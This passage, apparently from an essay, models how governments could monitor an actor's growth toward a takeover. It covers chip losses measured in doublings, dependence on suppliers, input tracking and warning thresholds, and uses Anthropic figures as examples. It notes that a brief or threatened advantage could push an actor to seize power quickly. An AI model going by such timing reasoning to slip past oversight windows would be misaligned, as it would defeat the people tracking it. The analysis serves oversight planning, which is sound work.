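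Losing seven eighths of its chips sets an actor back three doublings. If it has to buy new chips and its stock doubles every 105 days, recovering takes more than ten months. If it still has its models and finds another provider, it may recover in a week. A monitor should therefore record how easily an actor could replace what it has lost. Dependence on a few suppliers matters for the same reason. Ekonomist reports that Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. If each supplied a third, losing one would set Anthropic back about 0.6 of a doubling, and losing all three would leave it with almost nothing to run its models on.

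These falls do not always make a takeover less likely, because a brief advantage may be enough to take an actor past the point of no return. An actor that is strong enough for only one month a year has an annual average that looks harmless, so the highest value matters more than the average. But if a takeover would take a year, an advantage that lasts a month is probably not enough. An actor that expects to lose its advantage soon also has a reason to use it at once, so a government that threatens to cut off its chips could encourage it to act.

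### Logarithmic scales and inputs

One remedy is to count doublings instead of dollars or hours. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on this logarithmic scale, so changes of pace are easy to see. If two people disagree by a factor of two about how strong an actor must be to take over, they are one doubling apart, which at METR's rates moves the date by only three to six months. However, a logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so it cannot represent a company without an army or an actor that has lost everything. People are also tempted to extend a straight line, which is the mistake behind the forecast of 390 billion dollars.

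Another approach is to track inputs, such as chips, electricity and orders for data centres, because they change before the results do. In an earlier study of takeoff, Davidson measured progress by the share of human jobs that AI could do, weighted by economic value, and estimated that share from the computing power that developers would use. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. A measure of what AI could do gives an earlier warning than output because it doesn't depend on companies adopting AI.

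Data on inputs, such as computing, can also correct an extrapolation of revenue. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly 900 billion dollars, mostly on computing, with 451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That is about 108 billion dollars a year, less than three times its annualized spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If revenue kept growing elevenfold a year, the company would soon need far more computers than it has ordered. It can still order more, but outsiders who could see the orders would have some warning of that growth.

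Inputs are an imperfect measure because their usefulness changes. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then fell by nearly a fifth in the third, so anyone who predicted its revenue from its computing spending alone could have been badly wrong. A new algorithm could cause a larger error, and it would not show up in orders to suppliers.

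### Ranges and early warning levels

Because the growth rate is the largest source of error, a forecast should give a range of dates. Suppose an actor has one hundredth of the strength it would need for a takeover. It is 6.6 doublings away, which would take about 19 months if its strength doubled every 89 days and 43 months if it doubled every 196 days. Given a range of one and a half to four years, governments can see that they shouldn't count on having four. Measuring more often narrows the range because each forecast covers a shorter period. The forecasts from METR's fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of 22 over two years, but by only a little more than two over six months.

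A government also needs time to respond, so it has to set its warning level well below the dangerous one. The notice it needs is the age of its figures plus the time it takes to act. If the figures are six months old and passing and enforcing a law takes a year, it needs 18 months' notice.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Warning level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7-fold | 14% |
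| 131 days | 18-fold | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 71-fold | 1.4% |

If the dangerous level were half of world spending, the warning level for an actor growing at the fastest rate would be 0.7%. Anthropic's share is about 0.06%, a twelfth of that. About twenty countries are already above 0.7%, but their output takes decades to double, so their warning level should be close to the dangerous level. A single warning level for every actor would either cause false alarms about countries such as Poland or give too little warning about a fast-growing company.

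The dangerous level in this calculation must be the level at the point of no return. If Kokotajlo is right that an actor can pass that point with little output or spending of its own, half of world spending is far too high a figure for it. A lower warning level gives more notice but also more false alarms, and governments may ignore a warning after several false ones. Shortening the delays avoids this trade-off. At the fastest rate, cutting them from 18 months to six would raise the warning level from 1.4% to 24% of the dangerous level. A regulator that could see a developer's current figures and already had the legal power to act could therefore wait much longer before intervening.
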